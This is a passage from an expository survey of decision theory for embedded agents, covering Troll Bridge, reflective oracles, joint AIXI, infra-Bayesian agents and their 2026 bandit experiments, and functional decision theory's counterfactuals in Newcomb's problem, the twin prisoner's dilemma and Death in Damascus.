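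The order of the search also protects the agent from spurious proofs, much as a chicken rule does. In the agent that took the $5, an impossible act could look worthless, because anything follows from a false "if" part. Here the agent looks for the best outcome first, so an impossible act seems to lead to that outcome. Suppose PA proves that the algorithm does not select the $10. Then PA also proves that selecting the $10 leads to the best outcome. The search must therefore return either the $10, which would make PA wrong, or another act for which PA proves the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem no other act has that outcome, so the agent takes the $10.

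This protection exists only when the algorithm evaluates its own options. Suppose we use the same procedure to find the best option for a program that always outputs "low". The outputs "high", "medium" and "low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that the program never outputs "medium", so it also proves "if the program outputs medium, the outcome is 3". If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". Soares and Fallenstein take this as a sign that something is missing from the theory. However, one could also doubt that such a program has options at all, and they ask whether a rock with "low" written on it would count as an agent.

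No computer could run the procedure, because it requires determining when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein, however, intend it as a definition of the best act, not a practical method. The procedure also finds nothing useful if the outcome depends on chance or if PA is too weak to prove what follows from an act.

Predicting another player well can also put an agent at a disadvantage. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to predict her choice and adapt to it, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this, and its best response is to write 1. The human wins $9 because she cannot simulate the agent and so does not adapt to its choice.

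### Troll Bridge

These repairs all make the agent act against some of its own predictions, or at least be ready to. The Troll Bridge problem, whose results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat, penalizes this. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and crossing through the stream is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, and the agent then gets −10.

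In the version for a proof-based agent, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent chooses the act for which it can prove the highest payoff. It can easily prove that the stream gives 0, so it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing gives 10. Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
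2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing gives 10.
3. PA then proves both that crossing gives 10 and that crossing gives −10, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can confirm this by following the program. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

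The agent finds this proof and takes the stream. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the troll would never have blown up the bridge.

Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept every step and deny only that the agent has gone wrong. They can argue more simply that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe. That amounts to proving that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do so. On this view, the agent has correctly worked out what kind of agent would cross. Demski agrees that an agent that acts only on proof cannot justify crossing. The complaint is that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

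This defence is much weaker for agents that can take calculated risks. In Demski's second version, the agent uses probabilities and a chicken rule, which makes it take either act, crossing or staying off the bridge, if it gives that act a probability of zero. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected payoff, and stays off in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. We also assume the agent is certain of anything it can prove. If it has a 1% chance of crossing because of the chicken rule, we would expect it to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and to cross.

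But suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses. Since the agent was certain of getting −10, it must have crossed because of the chicken rule and not for the expected payoff, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent does not cross. The agent would give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid any loss, even one of 0.000001, because it regards the loss as certain.

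One objection is that the example doesn't reveal a general fault, because the argument depends on arbitrary details such as what the agent does in a tie. Demski answers that we can adapt the troll to the agent. If the agent crosses in a tie, we can have the troll treat that as a bad reason too, and the proof works as before.

Exploration would help only if exploratory crossings were safe. The troll may blow up the bridge during these too, since an agent that crosses at random does not do so because crossing is a good idea. Demski describes an agent that learns from both experience and proofs. It crosses safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, then finds the Löbian proof and never crosses again. The post states this result without proving it. By contrast, an agent that learns only by trial and error can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough, because its deliberate crossings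 succeed.

This comparison suggests rejecting the premise that an agent must fully believe every proof it finds. An agent that followed logic a little more loosely might never become certain that the bridge would blow up. But we would normally consider it an improvement to tie an agent's beliefs more closely to its proofs, and here doing so makes its decisions worse. A related objection is that a real agent finds only finitely many proofs, whereas Löb's theorem in its usual form is about everything PA can prove. The bounded version behind FairBot shows that such arguments can still apply to finite searches, but whether this one does depends on how long the proof is and how the agent revises its beliefs when it finds it.

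Others reject the premise that an agent should treat its act as evidence about its own reasoning. Demski compares the problem to a standard case against evidential decision theory that has the same structure as Cheryl's bananas. An evidential reasoner would avoid bananas because eating them is a sign of the deficiency, and the agent likewise avoids crossing because crossing is a sign of an inconsistency that leads to an explosion. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion. But the agent arguably needs to leave this inference out when deciding whether to cross.

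A chess example shows how such an inference can become circular. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she rejects the move. Her evidence about players in general is good, but she treats the move as a sign of incompetence before judging whether it is a good move. Demski concedes in the discussion below the post that it can be reasonable to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish. The objection applies to cases where the move looks foolish only because one expects mistakes to follow it.

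Casper describes a proposal that Demski had made elsewhere for dropping the inference. On an inferential theory of counterfactuals, if the agent accepts "if I crossed, I would get 10" and then crosses, it must conclude that it gets 10. What it expects from crossing must therefore agree with what it can prove about crossing. A subjective theory drops this requirement. Even if PA proves that crossing gives −10, the agent may still expect a gain from crossing when it compares its options. It would then cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Since the proof of P would not make P true, Löb's theorem no longer applies and the agent can cross.

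A subjective theory removes the Löbian argument by letting the agent's expectations differ from what it can prove, but it does not determine what those expectations should be. It would still allow an agent to expect nothing from the $10 bill. Demski also warns against simply giving up the chicken rule, because spurious proofs are far more common than trolls. An agent that does not use proofs about itself to judge its options therefore needs another source of expectations about acts it may never take.

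## Agents that learn in a world that predicts them

Learning is one such source. An agent can start with probabilities for many hypotheses about its world and revise them as it acts and observes the results, without proving anything about its own code. But if the world contains a predictor, the agent's hypotheses have to describe the predictor, whose forecasts depend on the agent. It isn't obvious that correct forecasts exist in such a world.

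No ordinary program can correctly forecast the output of every other program. Suppose that a program called Predictor reads a program's code and forecasts whether it will output 0 or 1. We can then write a program called Contrarian that runs Predictor on Contrarian's own code and outputs the opposite of the forecast. Any forecast is wrong, and if Predictor never finishes, there is no forecast. If X is the forecast and Y is Contrarian's output, a correct forecast requires X = Y while Contrarian's code makes Y = 1 − X, which is the same loop as before.

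Forecasting a probability doesn't help by itself, because Contrarian can output 0 when the forecast probability of a 1 is at least 1/2, and output 1 otherwise. Even a forecast of exactly 1/2 is then wrong, since Contrarian is certain to output 0.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query and that need not be a program itself. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. These answer questions about programs that can query the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a general definition, which is simplest for programs that output 0 or 1 and may use random bits. A query names a program and a fraction p, and asks whether the program's probability q of outputting 1 is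 greater than p. The oracle answers as follows:

- If q is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If q is less than p, the answer is no.
- If q equals p, the answer is random, and the oracle may give yes any probability.

Suppose Contrarian asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

1. Suppose q is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes, so Contrarian always outputs 0 and q is 0, a contradiction.
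2. Suppose q is less than 1/2. The answer is no, so Contrarian always outputs 1 and q is 1, another contradiction.
3. So q is 1/2, and the answer may be random. If it is yes with probability r, Contrarian outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. This equals 1/2 only if r is 1/2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. If Contrarian uses a threshold of 1/3 instead, q is 1/3 and the answer must be yes two-thirds of the time. Contrarian can estimate q as precisely as it likes by asking about higher and lower thresholds, but it can never confirm that q exactly equals a threshold, and it would need to know that to defeat the forecast.

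A program that outputs 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no has three consistent values of q: 0, 1/2 and 1. Reflective oracles can differ on such a program because the definition does not specify which value to use. They can also differ on programs that sometimes run forever. For these programs, the probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the oracle divides the missing probability between the two outputs.

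To prove that reflective oracles exist, Wyeth and colleagues consider a complete table of answers and probabilities for all programs. Each table determines which tables are consistent with it one step of computation later. Because the oracle may randomise its answer with any bias when q equals p, mixing two tables that are consistent with a given table produces another that is also consistent with it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some table is consistent with itself. Nash used a finite-dimensional version of the same theorem to prove that games have equilibria, and randomising plays the same role in both proofs.

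Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. However, nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied when players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another without knowing each other's plans at the start. Each player begins with probabilities for the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. If these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

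This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player considers a list of strategies, and the first player's best response is not on the second player's list. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, and so does her best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that one changes the first player's best response, and so on. We need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the list.

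Small lists with this property exist. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the list could contain every strategy that cooperates until a chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. But players with such a small list can learn very little about each other.

Wyeth and colleagues use the list of all strategies that a program with access to one particular reflective oracle can carry out. The list includes every computable strategy, and it also includes best responses because the oracle can compare two acts. To compare acts a and b, with expected values V(a) and V(b) on a scale from 0 to 1, the player writes a program that outputs "a" with probability (1 + V(a) − V(b))/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers yes if a is better and no if b is better. If the acts are equally good, it picks one at random.

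Players who have no reason to randomise can learn to do so. In repeated matching pennies, Bayesian players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. Players who use Thompson sampling don't need to know which game they are in. They repeatedly draw one hypothesis from their current beliefs and act on it for a while, and the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1. All these strategies can be limit-computable.

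Economists had proved several theorems suggesting that such a result was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, considered matching pennies with tiny random changes to the payoffs. Two acts then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players don't randomise, and at least one of them must fail to predict the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only a countable list of possibilities, which rules out such arbitrary changes. The oracle can also make the two acts exactly equal in value by adjusting its forecasts for programs that never halt.

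That reply depends on all the players using the same oracle, because otherwise they may settle on different fixed points. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate people. It is more natural for a single agent predicting itself.

### AIXI inside its environment

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal learning agent. It considers a class of environments that includes all computable ones, gives simpler environments more weight, updates these weights by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Like Alexei with his video game, AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the environment.

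The most direct way to put AIXI inside its environment is to treat its acts and observations as one long sequence generated by a single unknown program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI. Researchers had long assumed that joint AIXI would fail, because its acts are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes its behaviour exactly.

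Wyeth and Hutter make this failure precise with an environment that returns whichever digit, 0 or 1, the agent outputs. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, since "the environment copies the act" is one of its hypotheses and always predicts correctly. But for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next digit will be a copy. Its hypotheses must predict the acts as well as the copies, so each act changes their relative weights, and some sequences can keep shifting weight towards hypotheses that are wrong about the copying.

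The result assumes that an adversary picks the acts, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of acts itself. The failure also depends on the forecast probabilities for the next digit adding up to less than 1, which happens because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the acts. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

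A version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle avoids the difficulty because its hypotheses can describe agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach underappreciated, but note that it assumes unlimited computing power and so can't easily describe an agent that improves its own reasoning.

### Predicting acts and observations together

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has the agent predict its own acts and its observations as one sequence. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which describes both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. The agent updates its probabilities for these universes after each observation and each of its own acts. It evaluates an act by predicting what it would observe given that it has taken the act.

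Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma once, with the updateless agent's payoffs: 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With probability w, the agent is in a universe where the other player runs the same program. In half of those universes both cooperate, and in the other half both defect. In the remaining universes, each player tosses a fair coin to decide. One player's act does not influence the other's in any universe.

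If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other player does too rises from 1/2 to (1 + w)/2. If it defects, that probability falls to (1 − w)/2. The expected payoffs are therefore:

- Cooperate: 2 × (1 + w)/2 = 1 + w
- Defect: 3 × (1 − w)/2 + 1 × (1 + w)/2 = 2 − w

The agent cooperates if w is greater than 1/2. With w = 0.8, it values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2. A causal reasoner with the same beliefs would defect, because it would keep the other player's probability of cooperating at 1/2 whichever action it considered, and so would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

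Joint prediction leads to evidential reasoning because the agent treats its own act as data about which universe it is in. If its behaviour and the rest of the world are independent under its prior, it learns nothing about the world from its acts and behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. But the two are never independent under a prior that gives simpler universes higher probability. Describing a universe with two copies of one program takes less information than describing one with two unrelated programs, so universes with similar agents start out more probable.

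Even so, the evidential rule is a choice, and the paper also describes a causal alternative in which the agent updates on its observations but not on its acts. Its reasons for choosing the evidential rule include that the rule allows more cooperation and that today's large AI models estimate conditional probabilities. The two rules can differ by one term in a formula. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an equation in the original paper on Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent, leaves out the update on the latest act. Taken literally, the equation would make the agent a causal reasoner for one step.

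The agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the actual universe. This is another grain-of-truth condition, but here the agent's behaviour depends on its prior beliefs, so changing those beliefs also changes the universe they need to include. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that reflective oracles can meet the condition, and so can the reflective universal inductor, a new construction that predicts universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

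When several such agents play a repeated game, they approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

### Infra-Bayesianism

These results all require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it may have no hypothesis that describes the world completely. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than just one. For example, the set could contain every distribution in which a coin lands heads between 40% and 80% of the time. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected reward across the set, then picks the policy for which this is highest.

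Choosing by the worst case makes updating harder, as a small example shows. An agent will see either a red or a green light, each with probability 1/2, and must choose x or y if the light is red. It considers two distributions possible, with these rewards:

| | Green light | Red light, choose x | Red light, choose y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 6 | 2 |

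Before seeing the light, the agent expects at least 3 from planning x (5 under the first distribution, 3 under the second) and at least 1 from planning y (6 and 1), so it plans x. If it then sees red and ignores green, the worst case is 0 for x and 2 for y, so it switches to y.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording what the agent would have received in the cases it can now rule out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) represents each member of the set as a scaled probability distribution plus a constant. When the agent sees red, the constant for the first distribution increases by 5, which is half of the 10 it gives for green, and the constant for the second stays the same. The totals are then the same as before, and the agent still chooses x.

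An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms". Each arm has a fixed set of possible distributions. The agent doesn't know this set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it each time the agent chooses the arm. Over time the agent can learn what the adversary is able to do, though not what it will do next. Kosoy gives an algorithm for certain classes of hypotheses and proves a limit on how far its total reward falls short of what an agent that knew the sets could guarantee.

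### Newcomb's problem and pseudocausality

In this framework, the distributions that the agent considers possible may depend on its policy, and this is how Newcomb's problem enters. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

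10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This increases with p if α is greater than 0.55, so the best policy in that case is to always take one box. At α = 0.9, one-boxing yields $9 on average and two-boxing yields $2. The 0.55 threshold comes from the same calculation as Neal's 0.5005, but with smaller prizes.

Aryal and colleagues ran their agent on this problem, and it chose the best policy at every accuracy they tested. They had given the agent the rewards, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn and no set of distributions to guard against. Any agent that maximised the formula would do the same. The experiment shows that the framework can express Newcomb's problem, but the one-boxing comes from letting the prediction vary with the policy, a step that causal decision theorists reject.

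In the original theory, a condition called pseudocausality limits how the world may depend on the policy. If a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and a second policy could also have produced every history in it, then the distribution must be possible under the second policy too. In effect, the world cannot respond to what an agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

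Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor satisfies pseudocausality, because an agent who takes one box could not have produced a history in which the agent takes both. A variant with two transparent boxes violates it. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full, so an agent who would take both finds it empty. What that agent does next is also consistent with a policy of taking only the large box when it is full, since the two policies can act the same way when it is empty. Pseudocausality therefore requires the empty box to be possible under either policy. A worst-case reasoner expects the empty box, so it sees no advantage in being willing to leave the small one. A small chance that the predictor fills the large box regardless of the agent's policy removes the problem, because the two policies then differ in a situation that can arise.

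### The 2026 experiments

Besides Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on choices between two arms with rewards of 1 or 0. When they first gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in all four environments they tried, as the theory requires.

In the next experiment, the first arm's probability of paying out could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Both could change every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at a particular end of its range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the advantage depends on which Bayesian agent is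 used for comparison. The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps choosing the second arm even if the first pays better for a long time, because an adversary could be luring it into switching.

The last experiment contains actual traps. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is better. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns about the arms in the usual Bayesian way, but doesn't assign a probability to whether the world is risky. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows everything about the world. The table shows results for agents that always choose the arm that currently looks best.

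| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian who is badly wrong about the risk, but no better than one who is right about it. Thompson sampling hardly helps the mistaken Bayesian, whose median regret with it is 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times that of the well-informed Bayesian, because it almost always avoids the better arm. It also needs to know in advance that traps are possible and which arm would have one. The experiments therefore test caution about a known danger,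 not the broader claim that the framework copes with worlds the agent cannot describe. They involve only small problems in which the agent's situation doesn't change.

### What self-prediction leaves undetermined

An agent can predict its own choice perfectly and still not know what would happen if it chose differently. Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a reflective oracle to forecast the choice of one of Wyeth and colleagues' agents. These agents model the environment as a function that takes any act and returns probabilities for what happens next. The forecast is part of that environment and stays the same whichever act the agent considers, so the agent takes both boxes, as the oracle forecasts, and the opaque box is empty. An agent that updates on its own act, as in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, takes one box and finds it full. Both agents predict their own choice correctly,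 but they differ in what they expect from the choice they don't make.

More data may not correct such expectations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires the agent to give every possible history a positive probability, so that it can always calculate what to expect from an act. As in the cosmic-ray example, that expectation can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the agent in that example has taken the $5 a thousand times. Under some of its remaining hypotheses, it will take the $10 next and gain $10. Under others, it will take the $10 because of damage and end up with −$40. If both kinds predicted the first thousand rounds equally well, those rounds don't change their relative weights. The agent takes the $10 only if the first kind has more than 90% of the combined weight, because at 90% the expected value of taking the $10 is 10 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = $5. Otherwise it keeps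 taking the $5 and correctly predicting that it will.

The paper acknowledges that an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous may never change, and so never find out that it is wrong. In repeated games where players know their payoffs and see each other's actions, Kalai and Lehrer showed that such errors do little harm to ordinary Bayesian players, whose behaviour still matches that of some approximate Nash equilibrium. This result fails in more general environments, where the agent must also learn what rewards its actions would bring. Random exploration would provide the missing evidence, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

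An infra-Bayesian agent handles missing evidence by assuming the worst, which can make it even less willing to try something new. It also needs a specification of which distributions would be possible under each policy, including policies it will never adopt. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that any comparison with a policy the agent does not follow requires an assumption about what else would change. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies would stay the same. For two copies of one program, this would mean one copy could change its policy while the other did not.

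## Intervening on the output of a computation

Suppose the world is deterministic, so that the laws of nature and the state of the universe long ago together determine everything that happens, including that an agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes. If she had taken only one box, either that early state would have been different or something would have broken the laws. If the agent is a program, there is a third possibility. Its output follows mathematically from its code and input, so if these had been the same and the output different, some mathematical fact would have been different.

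Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes the puzzle with a function f that maps a problem x to an act. If f(x) = b, then f(x) = c is impossible. But an agent that is still working out f(x) has to ask what would follow if f(x) were c in order to compare b with c.

### Keeping the past or the laws

David Lewis held that if an agent had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have led her to act differently. An intervention do(A = a) resembles such a miracle because it overrides the equation that normally determines the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes before the miracle, so their contents stay the same and taking both pays more. A backtracking account keeps the laws and changes the past instead, so the prediction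 can change too, which favours taking one box.

Both accounts cause trouble for causal decision theory. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays only if something violates the laws of nature. She is certain that nothing does, so she declines. On Lewis's account, a miracle would have happened if she had accepted, and she would have won. Causal decision theory therefore seems to recommend accepting. An account on which the past would have been different has the same problem with a bet that the universe began in a different state.

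In 2023 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proposed a way to hold both the past and the laws fixed in counterfactuals. Schwarz (2023) explains and criticises this proposal in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. For Gallow, a counterfactual is true if some correct causal model implies it, and a model can be correct only if every combination of values for its variables is possible. One such model has variables for the act and for whether anything violates the laws. The act doesn't influence the laws in this model, so changing the act leaves them intact. Another model has variables for the act and the initial state of the universe, and changing the act leaves that state intact.

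It seems to follow that if the agent had acted differently, the laws and the initial state would both have been the same. That is impossible, because together they rule out the other act. Gallow blocks this inference on the grounds that no correct model contains variables for the laws, the initial state and the act, since one combination of their values is impossible. We may therefore say separately that the laws would have held and that the initial state would have been the same, but we may not assert the conjunction of the two claims.

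Schwarz objects that this leaves an agent without advice in simple cases. Suppose she can bet that the laws hold, winning $1 if they do and losing $1 if they don't, and can make a similar bet on the initial state. On Gallow's account she should accept each bet. But a single bet that pays the sum of the two depends on the laws and the initial state together, so no correct model covers it. (Schwarz's own figures for the combined bet don't quite match the sum, but the objection survives.)

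Schwarz also doubts Gallow's claim that the act has no influence on whether a miracle happens. Gallow has to defend this claim even if all the closest worlds with a different act contain a miracle, and does so by arguing that some of the closest worlds with the actual act contain one too. Schwarz replies that our own world has no miracles and is surely closer to itself than any world that has one. In the discussion below the post, Gallow answers that this measure of closeness would have an absurd result, because everything would count as a cause of a variable's value if the variable took that value only in exactly the actual world.

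### A variable for the output

A different approach holds the agent's code fixed and supposes that the code gives a different output. The motivation comes from a question Nozick raised when he published Newcomb's problem. He asked one-boxers why an agent should respond to the bad news that an act carries in Newcomb's problem, when nearly everyone ignores such news in medical cases such as Cheryl's bananas.

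Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers by asking what a causal reasoner would commit to in advance. In an example much like Cheryl's, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself offers some protection. A causal reasoner has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because the commitment wouldn't remove the gene. But before Newcomb's predictor examines her, she would commit to taking one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it. The two cases therefore differ even by causal standards. However, the argument doesn't show what she should do if she made no commitment and the predictor has already left.

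Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory represents a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which may run in several places. Functional decision theory, from Yudkowsky and Soares, develops the same idea into a procedure:

1. Add to the causal graph a variable F for the output of the agent's decision procedure in this situation.
2. Draw arrows from F to everything that runs the procedure or accurately represents it, such as the agent's act, a copy's act and a prediction.
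3. For each available act a, calculate the expected utility given do(F = a).
4. Take the act with the highest value.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in step 2 subjunctive dependence. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. Two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common origin. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a clerk who copies down a calculator's answer would write something else if the answer were different. If two calculators both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and neither colour depends on the other.

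In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the prediction both depend on F. Taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same values that evidential decision theory gives. In the gum problem, no arrow leads from F to the gene, so a functional decision theorist chews the gum, while an evidential reasoner doesn't.

An agent who reasons this way can predict that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that it is full. She still leaves the other box because, when she evaluates taking both, she imagines her procedure giving a different output, and the prediction changes along with it. She imagines this without believing that any signal travels back in time.

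The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs works the same way. Suppose each program gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Both acts depend on F, so do(F = cooperate) is worth $1,000,000 and do(F = defect) is worth $1,000. A program that reasons causally intervenes only on its own act, which leaves the other's act unchanged. Defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the other program does, so two such programs both defect and get $1,000 each.

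The new variable can also remove a loop. In the problem Death in Damascus, Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. A causal reasoner who expects to stay in Damascus prefers to flee, and one who expects to flee prefers to stay. Her forecast X has to match her act Y, but she prefers to do the opposite of what she forecasts. This is the loop X = Y and Y = 1 − X, which has no solution unless she is unsure what she will do.

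Let p be her probability of staying, and so also her probability that Death is in Damascus. The two options seem equally good to her when

(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which gives p = 0.5005. Each option then seems to be worth $499,500, although she knows that she will die either way. Now suppose someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give her a real 50% chance of survival. But with Death's location held fixed, the coin seems no better to her than the options she already has, so she refuses to pay for it. A functional decision theorist reasons that Death's location depends on F. She values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, and she buys the coin.

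### Which other facts change?

Step 2 requires a graph that already shows what depends on F, and there is no general rule for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical statement and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which that statement is true, but nobody knows how to define one. They therefore take the graph as given, and call inferring its arrows from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. We usually test a causal arrow by changing one thing and observing another, but we can't test the arrows from F this way because we can't change a function's value.

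They also consider asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision procedure, which is a possible supposition. This doesn't help, because the predictor examined the actual procedure. For the prediction to change, we have to imagine that the predictor forecasts the actual procedure as if it behaved like the alternative, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

The gap appears when the other program is not an exact copy. If the two programs differ only in the names of their variables, they compute the same function, and both acts depend on F. But suppose the near-copy has an extra line that makes it defect on Sundays, and today is Monday. It computes a different function, although it behaves identically today. If only programs with the same function depend on F, the extra line makes cooperation a mistake. If every program with the same output today depends on F,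 so does a program that always cooperates, and the agent should not treat that program as her twin.

The dependence could instead be a matter of degree. Suppose the near-copy's act follows F with probability r, and otherwise doesn't respond to F. Cooperating then gains an expected r × $1,000,000 through the other player and costs $1,000, so the agent should cooperate if r is greater than 0.001. At these stakes, a rough estimate of r would be enough, but the theory provides no method for estimating it.

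A predictor that works out the agent's output without running the agent's code presumably still depends on F, just as calculators of different designs give the same answers to sums. Neal considers a predictor that has no model of the agent's procedure and only checks how often people in the agent's category, such as "philosophy student", took one box. If the prediction doesn't depend on F, a functional decision theorist takes both boxes and tends to end up poorer than one-boxers, the same result that the theory's defenders hold against causal reasoners. To justify taking one box, she would have to suppose that past participants would have chosen differently if her own output had been different, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

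The philosopher William MacAskill questions whether there is always a fact about which function a machine computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same function as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but a different function if the sign means what it means here. Nothing inside the machine differs between the two cases, yet under functional decision theory an agent's choice could depend on which case she is in.

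### Are all such counterfactuals trivially true?

Logicians call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. On Lewis's closest-world account, every counterpossible is true, because there are no worlds where its "if" part holds. Counterpossibles are therefore useless for comparing acts on this account, as are Halpern's verdicts on equations with no solution.

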